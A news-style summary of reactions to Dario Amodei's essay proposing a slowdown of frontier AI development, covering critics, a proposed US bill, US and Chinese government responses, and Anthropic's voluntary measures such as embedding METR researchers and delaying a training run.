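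In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Dario Amodei's proposals but doubts they are strong enough. Companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little, and he says evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

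That fear also makes his own plan hard to carry out. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back China's development. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would give the public more time, but it would not stop a company from using its best models to build better ones.

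The slowdown in AI development that had begun by the end of November 2026 was voluntary. Six researchers from METR had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company could drop them. A law may have a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority, but Trump could veto it.
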